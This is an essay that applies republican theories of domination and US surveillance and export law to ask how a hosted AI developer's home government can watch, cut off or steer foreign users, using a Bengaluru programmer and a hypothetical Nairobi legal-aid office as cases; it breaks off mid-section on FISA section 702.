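# How a developer's home government can reach AI users abroad, and whether that power dominates them

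## Developers, their home states and users abroad

A programmer in Bengaluru, India, pastes some of her employer's code into Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and asks it to find a bug. The code goes to servers that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers run, where the model computes an answer and sends it back. The United States government is also involved, because Anthropic is an American corporation and American law determines what it must and may not do. This makes the United States Anthropic's *home state*. The programmer is a *foreign user*, neither a citizen nor a resident of that state. She has an agreement with Anthropic but none with the American government, and she can't vote in American elections.

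Most people who use the leading models are in her position. They live under one government's laws, but another government can give orders to the company whose servers they depend on. Law and engineering determine how far such orders can reach a user abroad, but we need political philosophy to judge whether the mere possibility of them makes her less free.

### What the firm controls

Claude is a *hosted model*, which means it runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and people use it over the internet. A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called its *weights*, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so the programmer can send requests to the model but never has a copy.

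The firm therefore holds logs of what she asked and what the model answered, for as long as it chooses or the law requires. It can suspend her account. It can write system instructions, which the model receives before her message and which she does not normally see, and a business that builds a product on the model can add its own. The firm can also replace the model or train it further without asking her, so the same question can get a different answer in March than it got in January.

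An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published, so that others can run it without the developer. Several of the best known are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If the programmer's employer downloads such a model and runs it on its own machines, the logs stay on those machines and there is no account for anyone abroad to suspend. The employer also writes the system instructions and decides when to change versions. The developer cannot withdraw the copy, but whatever it trained into the weights, including which subjects the model avoids, remains until somebody trains it out. The developer may also decline to publish its next model.

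Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) draw the same line in *Sovereign by necessity*, between dependence on a service that foreigners operate and possession of something a country can run under its own control. Possession is expensive, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), which at one byte each would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has. A company without such hardware may have the weights of an open-weight model, but it must rent the hardware to run them from a cloud provider. That provider then has the company's account and perhaps its logs, and it has a home state too.

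Running a model locally does not guarantee that it stays independent. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that regular updates, further training on users' feedback and links to outside services can all reintroduce foreign dependence, and can gradually change a model's behaviour if nobody in the country using it has the means to check it.

### Where the computing power and the users are

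Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked foundation models come from one or the other. They draw on an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The total of 82% is somewhat less than the 90% given above, probably because the two figures measure different things. Epoch used customs records to estimate where chips ended up, and a company can control chips in another country. The gap is even wider when measured by ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an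 estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The rest of the world has little AI computing power. Europe's major AI data centres, counting only those their owners have disclosed, together appear to contain less computing power than the single site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This is cruder evidence, because the count gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant campus.

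By contrast, almost 90% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, or about 800 million people, live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, which cites figures from the tracking firm Sensor Tower. This is an outside estimate, but OpenAI's own disclosures fit it reasonably well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put weekly users in India alone at 100 million, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia.

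Anthropic's published figures for Claude measure use, not the number of users. Anthropic put the American share of worldwide use at 21.6%, which leaves more than three-quarters abroad. India ranked second. In a sample of about 975,000 conversations from one week of November 2025, Anthropic attributed 5.8% of consumer use to India. Over half of that came from Delhi and three states, including Karnataka, where Bengaluru is, which matches the geography of the country's software industry. The figures don't separate foreigners from Americans travelling abroad, but doing so would hardly change the overall pattern.

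### What the home state can reach

Every state has some power over the companies that sell within its borders. India could block Claude on Indian networks, fine an Indian subsidiary, or require a licence to do business there. Its strongest threat is to close its market, but doing so would take the model away from the programmer it meant to protect.

The home state has more leverage, because most of the firm lies inside its jurisdiction. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Court papers would go to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, at a San Francisco address. The company has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, an American exchange. An executive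 who defied a lawful order would have to answer to an American judge, and staff who live in the country are subject to its criminal law and, if they are foreigners, its immigration law.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports from the same filing that Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI under an agreement that runs into 2029. At full capacity, the SpaceXAI agreement alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $18.6 billion over six months, which is more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

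So if the firm moved its head office to Dublin or Singapore, it would still owe American suppliers these sums and depend on their machines. It would also have to take the weights with it, which could require a licence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under *export control*, meaning that a company needs the government's permission to send the technology abroad or transfer it to a foreign person. The next administration rescinded the rule that May, but the statute behind it remains in force.

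The home state is often an influential customer too. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus lists several US government actions against the company as business risks: a February 2026 presidential order that federal agencies stop using its models, a Defense Department designation of the firm as a supply-chain risk, and the June export restrictions that led it to switch off two models for every customer. Anthropic warned investors that similar actions could happen again.

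Foreign markets counterbalance the home state's power to some extent. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that a growing share of revenue from users abroad gives American developers a commercial reason to keep serving them, but that the June restrictions overrode it. The number of foreign users also overstates their worth to a firm. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and as a guide to advertising revenue, The Decoder cites the social media company Pinterest, which brings in $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. A large foreign state can still do damage. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic, in its filing, foresees Beijing answering American restrictions by limiting access to American models. But such limits keep a product out of only one country, whereas the home state can order a change in the product, or in who gets it, everywhere at once.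 Beijing has the same power over a Chinese developer that serves its models from its own computers.

### Freedom under a kindly master

Suppose that the American government never used any of this against the programmer. Would she have anything to complain about?

The republican theory of freedom, named after the tradition of the Roman republic, approaches such questions through the example of a slave with a kindly master, which Hamilton (2025) sets out in *Digital Domination*. The master never interferes with the slave's life, though he could at any moment. On the view that Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free so far as others do not obstruct them, so the slave is largely free. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner, who revived the republican theory in the late twentieth century, hold that he is unfree because he lives as he likes only with the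 master's permission. A prudent slave will watch the master's moods and adjust what he does to suit them, so the master controls him even without interfering.

*Interference*, one of the three terms the theory rests on, is the deliberate worsening of a person's choices by removing an option, attaching a burden to it or misrepresenting it. Anthropic would remove an option if it closed the programmer's account, attach a burden to one if it demanded her passport before letting her in, and misrepresent one if it had the model present a slanted answer as neutral. A power failure that takes Claude offline for an afternoon does not count, since nobody intended it.

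*Arbitrary power* is power to interfere that the people subject to it do not control. Despite the name, such power need not be capricious. A master who follows strict rules of his own making still has arbitrary power over his slaves, and a government can have it while acting lawfully and for good reasons. Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, traces this reading to later work where Pettit writes of "uncontrolled" power. *Domination* is being subject to another's arbitrary power, whether or not the other ever uses it. In Pettit's early formula, which Hamilton quotes, the dominating party can interfere "with impunity and at will" in some of the choices open to the other. Because only some choices need be affected, the theory can apply to the programmer even though nobody owns her, and domination over the tools of her work is less serious than slavery.

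Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whom Hamilton cites as defenders of freedom as non-interference, dispute the theory. They think the older view can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. A master with a whip prevents the slave from combining certain actions, such as insulting him and then walking away unhurt, and the older view can count that as a loss of freedom. The size of the loss depends on how probable interference is, so a slave whose master is very unlikely to interfere loses little freedom. On this view, the programmer should ask how often her model's home state has given orders that affect people like her, and how likely another one is. Pettit would have her also ask what she could do about such an order.

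Republicans also distinguish domination by private parties from domination by a state. As Aytac explains, Pettit treats private domination, in families, workplaces and markets, as a matter of social justice, which the state should put right. He treats domination by the state as a matter of political legitimacy, which should be remedied by democratic control. He considers it the more urgent problem because citizens cannot rely on a state they do not control to protect them from one another. Aytac objects to sorting cases by who holds the power. He argues that a social media company that regulates political speech, though private, dominates people as citizens, in what he calls a "quasi-public" way.

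The programmer's case doesn't fit the scheme neatly. Anthropic's power over her account is private, and India could regulate it. The United States' power is state power, which Pettit would put under the democratic control of the state's citizens, but she is not one of them. Hamilton notes that the republican writers Skinner and Pettit both worried about states dominated by other states or by multinational corporations. A government that reaches an individual abroad through a company is a further case.

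A developer's home government can reach a user abroad in four ways. It can use *compelled disclosure*, a legal order to hand over data about users, to obtain what she typed and what the model replied. It can order the developer to cut off her access to a model she already uses. It can influence which customers get a new model and when. It can also pressure the developer over what its models will say and what they will refuse to do for everyone who uses them.

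## How a government can hold power over users through a firm

Each of these four routes passes through a company. Philosophers usually explain domination with two-party examples, such as a master who needs nobody's permission to beat his slave. But the American government has to get Anthropic to open or close the programmer's account, and Anthropic has lawyers and interests of its own. We can call it *domination at one remove* when a government dominates someone through a third party that it can direct.

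### Four conditions

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett finds domination where one party depends on a relationship, the other has more power within it, and nothing effectively constrains how the stronger party uses that power. He measures dependence by how much the weaker party would lose by leaving. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Lovett and Pettit define a person as free in a choice when no one has "the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. Neither definition was written for AI companies. The conditions below combine the two and split the stronger party into a government and a firm.

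1. *Capacity*: the firm can watch, remove or alter something the user relies on.
2. *Command*: the government can get the firm to do so at a cost the government will bear.
3. *Dependence*: the user cannot leave cheaply.
4. *Lack of control*: nobody answerable to the user controls how the government uses this power.

Capacity, command and dependence together give the government power over the user, and lack of control turns that power into domination. All of these come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one person can dominate another without having total power over them, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts any degree of domination as some loss of freedom.

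Under the command condition, the costs that limit a government's command are those that other people can impose on it. A government could in principle send soldiers to seize a data centre, but it would suffer such damage in the courts and the markets that the possibility adds little to its power. Its own goodwill is not a limit of this kind, since Lovett and Pettit insist that protection must hold whatever the powerful party wants. A president who could cut off Kenyan users with a signature, but would rather not, still has full command of the firm.

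Republican theorists disagree about who or what must control power to keep it from being arbitrary. According to Lovett and Pettit, some think it must be the person herself, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by people who make common cause with her, or by suitable legal constraints. If only a government's own voters can control it, its power over people abroad will always be arbitrary. If a court can also control it, a Kenyan with no vote in America might be safe, provided that American law covers her and that judges would apply it against the president's wishes. A court that must hear her case and can reverse the government's order is answerable to her in the relevant sense.

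### A legal-aid office in Nairobi

A hypothetical legal-aid office in Nairobi has three lawyers and several hundred clients a year, most of them tenants facing eviction. A paralegal types the facts of each case into a model that an American company hosts in the United States, the model drafts a letter to the landlord, and a lawyer checks and signs it. Over two years the office has rewritten its forms around this tool, and it now serves twice as many clients as it could without it. In this example, American officials can also order the company to hand over the drafts or close the account, and the office has nowhere to complain. All four conditions therefore hold, and the American government dominates the office in its choice of how to work.

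If the office instead runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer has no drafts to hand over and no account to close, so an order to the developer would not affect the office's daily work.

Suppose the model runs on American servers again, but no statute lets officials order the company to drop a Kenyan customer, and the company holds no government contract or licence they could threaten. Officials can ask it to drop the customer, but it can refuse without suffering for it. The company could still close the office's account for its own reasons, but the office no longer has to worry about the government.

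If the government could again command the company, but the lawyers could go back to their old templates and lose twenty minutes a letter, a threat to cut them off would be a nuisance they could ignore. Switching to a second model would work equally well, but only if its developer had a different home government. Moving from one American model to another would leave the office just as exposed to the American government. Even if the lawyers left, the drafts already on the company's servers would stay there.

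Finally, suppose the office is still dependent, but officials must give it notice and reasons, and it can take their order to an independent tribunal with the power to cancel it. The office might lose its case and then lose the model, but that would be interference without domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates this combination with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and has the friend promise to wait at least a day after he asks before returning it. The friend then obstructs him, but on terms the drinker set. The office has much less say than the drinker, since it did not write the rules, but the tribunal means that officials can no longer act as they please.

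### Governments at the hubs of networks

Governments vary enormously in their power to command firms. Kenya's government, for example, could hardly make an American company cut off customers in Canada. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), offers an explanation of why only a few governments have this kind of power.

They describe the world economy as a set of networks made up of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. A few nodes have far more ties than the rest because newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many, some services gain value as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn faster than firms at the edge. Traffic therefore concentrates in a few hubs. Businesses built these hubs to save money, and governments later began using them for another purpose.

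One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a New York bank. By 2016 the banks had become dependent on SWIFT instead, and it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries.

A government with jurisdiction over a hub can demand the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The government can also block or punish others' use of the hub, which is the *chokepoint effect*. Besides jurisdiction, the government needs laws and agencies that let it give such orders. European privacy law, for instance, limits what internet companies may collect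 and store, so European governments have less information to demand from them.

In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought that the United States could use the panopticon effect over the internet but lacked the domestic institutions to use the chokepoint effect. Export control law has since supplied the missing institution for hosted AI models. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the American directive of June 2026 required licences for Anthropic to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

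Farrell and Newman's account is better evidence for capacity and command than for dependence. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks are on it, and it cannot usefully leave unless they leave too. The Nairobi office does not use its model to reach other users, so it can switch models without persuading anyone else to switch. Frontier models come from so few countries mainly because the computing power costs so much. Farrell and Newman themselves say their account excludes markets that have many suppliers and no need for a shared network.

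SWIFT also forwards messages that banks have written, whereas a language model composes its own answers. A government that controls the hub can therefore change the answers users receive, which neither effect covers.

### Watching, withdrawing and steering

Power to do these things amounts to domination only if doing them can be interference, meaning a deliberate worsening of someone's choices. Withdrawing the model removes an option, but it is less clear that officials worsen users' choices deliberately. When they bar all foreigners from a model, they may have hostile hackers in mind and never consider users in Nairobi.

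In *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament*, de Zwart retells an example from the critic Matthew Kramer. Simon locks a room to confine Molly, unaware that Mark is also inside. Kramer thinks it odd to call Molly unfree but Mark merely stuck when the same lock holds them both. Unlike Simon, officials who write "any foreign person" into an order know that the words cover people in Kenya, whether or not they are thinking of anyone there. That seems deliberate enough to count as interference with the office. An American customer who loses the model because the company cannot tell him apart from the foreigners is more like Mark.

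Watching is harder to classify. If an American agency reads the office's drafts and does nothing further, the paralegal can write the same letters as before. But the agency has replaced her option of drafting a client's letter in confidence with the option of drafting it with an uninvited reader. According to de Zwart, Pettit replied to Kramer that coercion replaces options as well as removing them, and the same seems true of reading someone's confidential papers. If the company had led her to believe that nobody else would see the drafts, it has also misrepresented the option. She has lost the confidential option even though she doesn't know it, just as Kramer himself says that a man in a locked room is unfree to leave whether or not he has tried the door.

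Watching someone can be part of controlling them even when it is not interference. Pettit counts it as control when one person watches what another does and is ready to step in only if needed. An agency that reads the office's letters learns which ones it would want to stop.

Steering the model's answers can interfere with users by deceiving them. Lovett and Pettit's examples of interference include deceiving a person about the availability or value of her options. Suppose Washington pressured the developer into training its model to leave out one of the claims a tenant could bring against an American-owned landlord. The letters would seem as good as before, and the office's clients would lose a claim without hearing of it. If the model openly refused to write such letters, the office would also lose an option, but a lawyer could write them without the model.

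A change in a model's answers is not necessarily steering, since developers also retrain models to correct mistakes. Showing that a government has made an answer worse requires knowing what the model would have produced without the pressure, which users rarely know. Changes in what a platform shows are easier to detect. *Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025), a republican analysis of social media, reports that before Turkey's 2023 elections, Twitter, now X, agreed to withhold certain posts from Turkish users at the request of the country's president, who was a candidate in a close race. The company agreed even though Turkey is not its home state.

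### Whether anyone has a right to a foreign product

An American official might reply that nobody in Nairobi has a right to an American product, that a shop does not dominate the people it declines to serve, and that the office was always free to use something else. De Zwart considers the same reply on behalf of Google, that nobody is forced to use it. He gave Google up in 2014 and had to work hard to replace his email, calendar and photo album with tools that worked less well. He still felt freer, which is hard to explain if freedom is just a matter of how many options one has.

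The official is right that there is no such right, but domination doesn't depend on one. Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* describes a landlord who can evict a tenant at will when she has nowhere else to live. If voting is public, he can also use the threat of eviction to tell her how to vote. This power over her politics is no less objectionable because he owns the house. Similarly, a government that could withdraw the office's model could demand that the office drop a case against an American company.

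Jaarte's main example concerns investors who threaten to move their money abroad if a government raises taxes. No government has a right to their investment, but he thinks the investors still dominate the country's citizens. This is controversial among republicans, because the investors act separately and Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate. The case of the office avoids this objection, since everyone agrees that a government is an agent.

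The shop analogy is also an odd fit, because in a shop the seller decides whom to serve. In Nairobi, the company wants to sell and the office wants to buy, but a government prevents the sale. Even if the argument justifies a company in refusing Kenyan customers, it gives less support to a government that stops a willing company from serving them.

The objection is right about two things. First, if the United States had never let the model into Kenya, the office would have organised its work around something else, and it would be a stretch to say that anyone had worsened its choices. Withdrawing a tool after two years of reliance is different. Second, it matters how important the choice is. Jaarte, following Pettit, distinguishes domination in a particular choice from domination of a person, which requires power over her basic liberties. Those include political liberties and depend on things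 such as food, healthcare and housing, but not on a drafting tool. So the American government dominates the office in only one of its choices. The stakes are higher for a tenant who will lose her home without the letter.

### Power that nobody uses

Presumably, no American official has ever thought about this office. Carter and Kramer measure a loss of freedom by how probable interference is, so they would see almost no loss here. Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community. In de Zwart's account of the example, the giant could rule the others if he wanted to, but he loathes the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks it absurd to call the giant's neighbours unfree.

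Pettit answers that the neighbours have less to fear when the giant retreats but are no freer. Jaarte thinks they have lost standing, because a society that leaves some people at another's mercy treats them as people whose basic liberties their superiors may take away, even if the superiors never do.

Republicans are interested in probability too. Let *p* be the chance that the American government comes to want the office cut off, and *q* the chance that it succeeds if it wants to. Carter and Kramer care about roughly the product of the two. If *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.9, the chance of a cut-off is 0.0009. A friendlier president who halves *p* reduces that chance to 0.00045, and so does a tribunal that halves *q*. Carter and Kramer would value the two improvements equally. Lovett and Pettit would say that only the tribunal protects the office from domination, because they want *q* to be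 as low as possible whatever *p* is.

Simpson accepts this picture and argues that it makes freedom impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could do it alone. All three are kind, but the slave still depends on their goodwill, so by republican standards they dominate him. But everyone is in this position, because their neighbours could always gang up on them. Pettit can't dismiss such collective powers as unreal, because he himself says that citizens keep their government in check by being able to rise against it together. Simpson argues that if citizens can combine against the state, they can also combine against any one citizen. He concludes that we have to rely on other people's virtue.

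In reply, Lovett and Pettit distinguish people who might one day form a team from people who can already act as one. Two residents who would each like to attack a woman jogging in the park cannot do it together unless each knows what the other wants and they have a plan to meet, and strangers normally have neither. By contrast, white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century might all know that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the others would support the demand. They dominated that customer even on days when none of them made it.

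I find no such clean answer for Simpson's three masters, and neither quite do they.

They concede that masters who know one another could easily agree on a plan. They say the slave then has reason to fear future domination, although nobody dominates him yet. That difference is slight for someone in the slave's position. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible but finds its demand for protection too vague to say definitely.

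The American government and an AI company are much more like the customers in the café than the strangers in the park, because officials know which statute to use, the company's lawyers know what an order under it looks like, and each side knows that the other knows. So the reply to Simpson doesn't undermine the office's complaint. If Simpson were right, the office would have no particular complaint, because it would be no worse off than anyone else with neighbours.

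Niko Kolodny (*The Pecking Order*, 2023) raises a related objection. According to Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Kolodny thinks republicans object to others' being able to interfere at will, when the real problem is relations of inferiority. In earlier work, which Lovett and Pettit dispute, Kolodny held that a firm disposition not to use power is enough to prevent subordination. Icardi answers with Dorothea Gädeke's view that a power to interfere is domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality. Gädeke (2019) distinguishes domination from opportunistic power, such as a mugger's over someone alone in a park at night. On her view, the office has a stronger case for being considered dominated than the mugger's victim does, because American law and data centres will still be there under the next president.

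Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, takes a roughly middle position. She describes unfreedom as being subject to a risk of arbitrary interference, and argues that in some circumstances it can depend on what people are warranted in believing about that risk. Since June 2026, foreign users of the most advanced American models have had good grounds to believe they could be cut off, so for those models the two camps are closer in practice than in theory. They remain further apart on forms of interference with fewer documented cases.

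### A firm that refuses

So far the company has done as the government wished, but it might refuse. Kolodny has proposed a test for such cases, without endorsing it, which Simpson calls the Can Do test. Under this test, the government has the power to interfere if the interference would happen when the government wanted it and everyone else's will stayed fixed. The government therefore has the power if the company obeys lawful orders as a matter of course, but lacks it if the company would refuse and could survive refusing.

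But the office is not yet free. In a variant of Simpson's example, one of the three masters is eager to attack the slave but needs help from one of the other two, who are kind. The eager master dominates nobody, since he can do nothing alone. The slave is at the mercy of the kind masters, because either could change her mind. A stubborn company is in the same position as the kind masters. It shields the office from Washington only as long as it stays stubborn, and a new chief executive could change that.

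A company's willingness to refuse an order is also of little use if it can't hold out. A government can fine the company, prosecute its staff or cancel its contracts until it gives in. If the company goes to court and wins, it is the court that protects the office. The company has still helped the office, which may never have heard of the order, let alone been able to challenge it. This kind of resistance makes it harder and slower for the government to get its way, but it ends the government's power over the office through the company only where the government would have to give up.

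Lovett denies that domination is transitive, and Simpson agrees. A government may dominate a company, and the company a user, without the government dominating the user. For example, the government might have power over the company's taxes and accounts but not over how it treats its customers. One therefore has to ask separately whether the government can compel disclosure, order the company to cut users off, decide who gets a new model, or change what the model says.

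### The firm's own power

The company would have power over the office even if no government were involved. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) illustrates this kind of power with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. Under Musk the company restored many banned accounts, briefly banned several journalists and blocked links to a competitor, Mastodon. That December he asked users whether he should step down as head of the company and promised to abide by the result. Of more than 17 million votes, 57.5% were in favour. He stepped down as chief executive the following May but still owned the company. He may have considered users' interests throughout, but nothing obliged him to do so.

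An AI company can rewrite its terms or retire a model in much the same way, but its power covers only its own service, and it loses a paying customer whenever it drops one. If the office dislikes one American company, it can try another, but all of them answer to the same government. Competition between the companies may help less than it seems to if they all impose similar terms. Jaarte describes a fisherman downstream of two factories whose waste kills the fish only if both dump it. Neither owner can ruin him alone, but he has to pay one of them to stop.

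A government can also use the office's drafts in ways that no company can, such as by refusing a visa to the lawyer who signed them. The remedies differ too, because Kenya can regulate an American company's business in Kenya but cannot overrule the American government. Lovett and Pettit mention in a footnote that international institutions might control a state from outside, but they set that possibility aside.

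## Orders to hand over users' data

American police and intelligence agencies demand chat histories under the same laws they have long used to demand emails from technology companies. How well those laws protect a user abroad depends on whether the officials are investigating a crime or gathering intelligence.

### A warrant for a programmer's chats

Suppose FBI agents in California believe that someone stole source code from an American company, and that part of it reached the firm in Bengaluru where the programmer works. They want to see what she pasted into Claude. She need not be a suspect, because American law lets agents search wherever they have good reason to expect evidence.

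The agents can start by asking Anthropic to preserve the user's data, which doesn't require a judge. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to keeping a user's data for 90 days after such a request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. This preserves logs that the company might otherwise have deleted before the agents return with a legal order.

That order would come under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act covers businesses that let people send and receive communications, and businesses that store or process data for the public. No court has settled whether a chatbot is either, but the law firm Perkins Coie's *Old doctrines new terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers agreed many chatbots are probably both. The government also seems to think the Act covers chatbots. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre for internet law, examined a sworn statement in which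 a Homeland Security agent treated ChatGPT's prompts and responses as the contents of stored communications, though he avoided specifying which kind of business OpenAI was. A chatbot outside the Act would not be safer for the programmer, because the Act also restricts what companies may disclose.

The agents can get her name, email address and payment details with a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval. For her prompts and Claude's answers, they would normally need a search warrant. To get one, they must show a judge *probable cause*, meaning good reason to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime. OpenAI discloses content to American police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

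The constitutional basis for requiring a warrant is less secure. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a bank's customer could not expect privacy in records he had given the bank. Read broadly, that ruling would also cover anything people type into a company's website. In 2018 the Court made an exception for 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal ruling on chat histories as of May 2026. The Court has since decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about location data that Google held. The ruling does not extend to chatbot prompts, but Best Lawyers, a legal publisher, thinks its reasoning does. Even a ruling that protected prompts might not help the programmer, because it is unclear whether the American Constitution protects a foreigner abroad at all.

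Investigators can also use a warrant to identify a user from a prompt. The Congressional Research Service describes one from September 2025, in a child exploitation case where investigators knew the suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had shared the answer. The warrant described the account by that exchange and ordered OpenAI to hand over the user's name, credentials, session histories and internet addresses for April 2025. Agents seeking such a warrant may not know which country the user lives in until the company responds.

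The programmer might not find out about a government request for her data. Anthropic says it will notify users of such a request unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. But a judge can order the company not to tell the user if, for example, a warning might lead someone to destroy evidence. OpenAI tells the user once such an order expires. If the government has a warrant, the Act does not require it to notify her, so she depends on the company's policy, which the company could change.

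Even if she hears about a warrant in time, the Act gives customers no procedure for contesting it before the company complies. Anthropic can contest it, and says it challenges or rejects requests that are too broad or legally deficient. If prosecutors later charged her in an American court, she could ask the judge to exclude the evidence, but that wouldn't help if they used her chats against someone else.

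### Control of the data and its location

It makes no difference whether Anthropic keeps her chats in Virginia or Mumbai. Until 2018 it might have.

In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over account details stored in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which it stored in Dublin. The government argued that Microsoft would be disclosing the emails in the United States, where its staff could open them. Microsoft replied that the search would take place in Ireland, and that the government should ask Ireland for help under its treaty with the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. It reasoned that the Stored Communications Act was meant to protect users' privacy, that the invasion of privacy would happen where the emails were stored, and that Congress had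 never said the Act applied abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. A month later Congress changed the law, the government obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case without deciding it.

The new law was the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data). Its central rule, now section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, requires a provider to disclose communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. Appleton (2026), in *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, reads these words as covering data held by an American company's foreign subsidiaries. He criticizes the Act and wants Canada to break off its talks with the United States about an agreement under it, but the text supports his reading.

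OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and its policy requires foreign agencies that want these users' data to use Irish legal process, with some exceptions. This policy can't bind an American judge. If staff in San Francisco can retrieve a German user's chats, the judge could find that the American company controls the chats and order it to hand them over. The Irish company protects users from such an order only if the American company can't retrieve their data.

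Microsoft has acknowledged the problem for its own cloud. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French government data would never reach American authorities without French authorisation. As Appleton reports, he answered "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" (no, I cannot guarantee it). He also told the senators that it had never happened. His testimony is good evidence that the American government has this power, but it provides no evidence that the government has used it against France. It would have been strange for him to give the guarantee, since that would have meant promising that Microsoft would defy a valid American order.

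Appleton notes that Microsoft pledged in December 2025 to challenge American demands for Canadian data. But he also cites a series of cases from the 1980s in which American courts heavily fined the Bank of Nova Scotia for not complying with subpoenas, even though complying would have broken foreign law.

The CLOUD Act gives providers one special way to object to an order for the contents of a user's communications. Within 14 days of receiving the order, a provider can ask the court to modify or cancel it if the provider reasonably believes that the user is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge may then cancel the order only if disclosure would actually break that law and the interests of justice require cancelling it. The judge weighs factors such as both governments' interests, the penalties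 the company would face, the user's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the evidence another way.

A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act and its own law gives providers similar rights to object. So far only the United Kingdom and Australia have agreements. India and Kenya do not, so Anthropic could not file this motion for the programmer or for the legal-aid office in Nairobi. It could still make the older argument that courts should avoid conflicts with foreign law out of respect for other states, which the Bank of Nova Scotia made and lost. The motion helps even a British user less than it seems to, because it works only where a legal obstacle to disclosure remains, and the agreements exist to remove such obstacles. Users also cannot file the motion themselves, because that right belongs to the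 company.

The Act can also reach communications and cloud providers based outside the United States if they do enough business there. According to Appleton, the Justice Department describes this jurisdiction as "strictly constrained" by the Constitution, but he thinks a stock exchange listing, a subsidiary or American customers could be enough to establish it. The threshold would depend on the facts of each case, so a foreign AI company that sells to Americans can't be sure it is outside American jurisdiction.

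### Intelligence collection

An intelligence agency can obtain the programmer's data without a judge ever considering her case. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, a special court approves whole surveillance programmes, one year at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit rules to the court for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves the rules, officials choose the targets themselves and direct communications companies to help.

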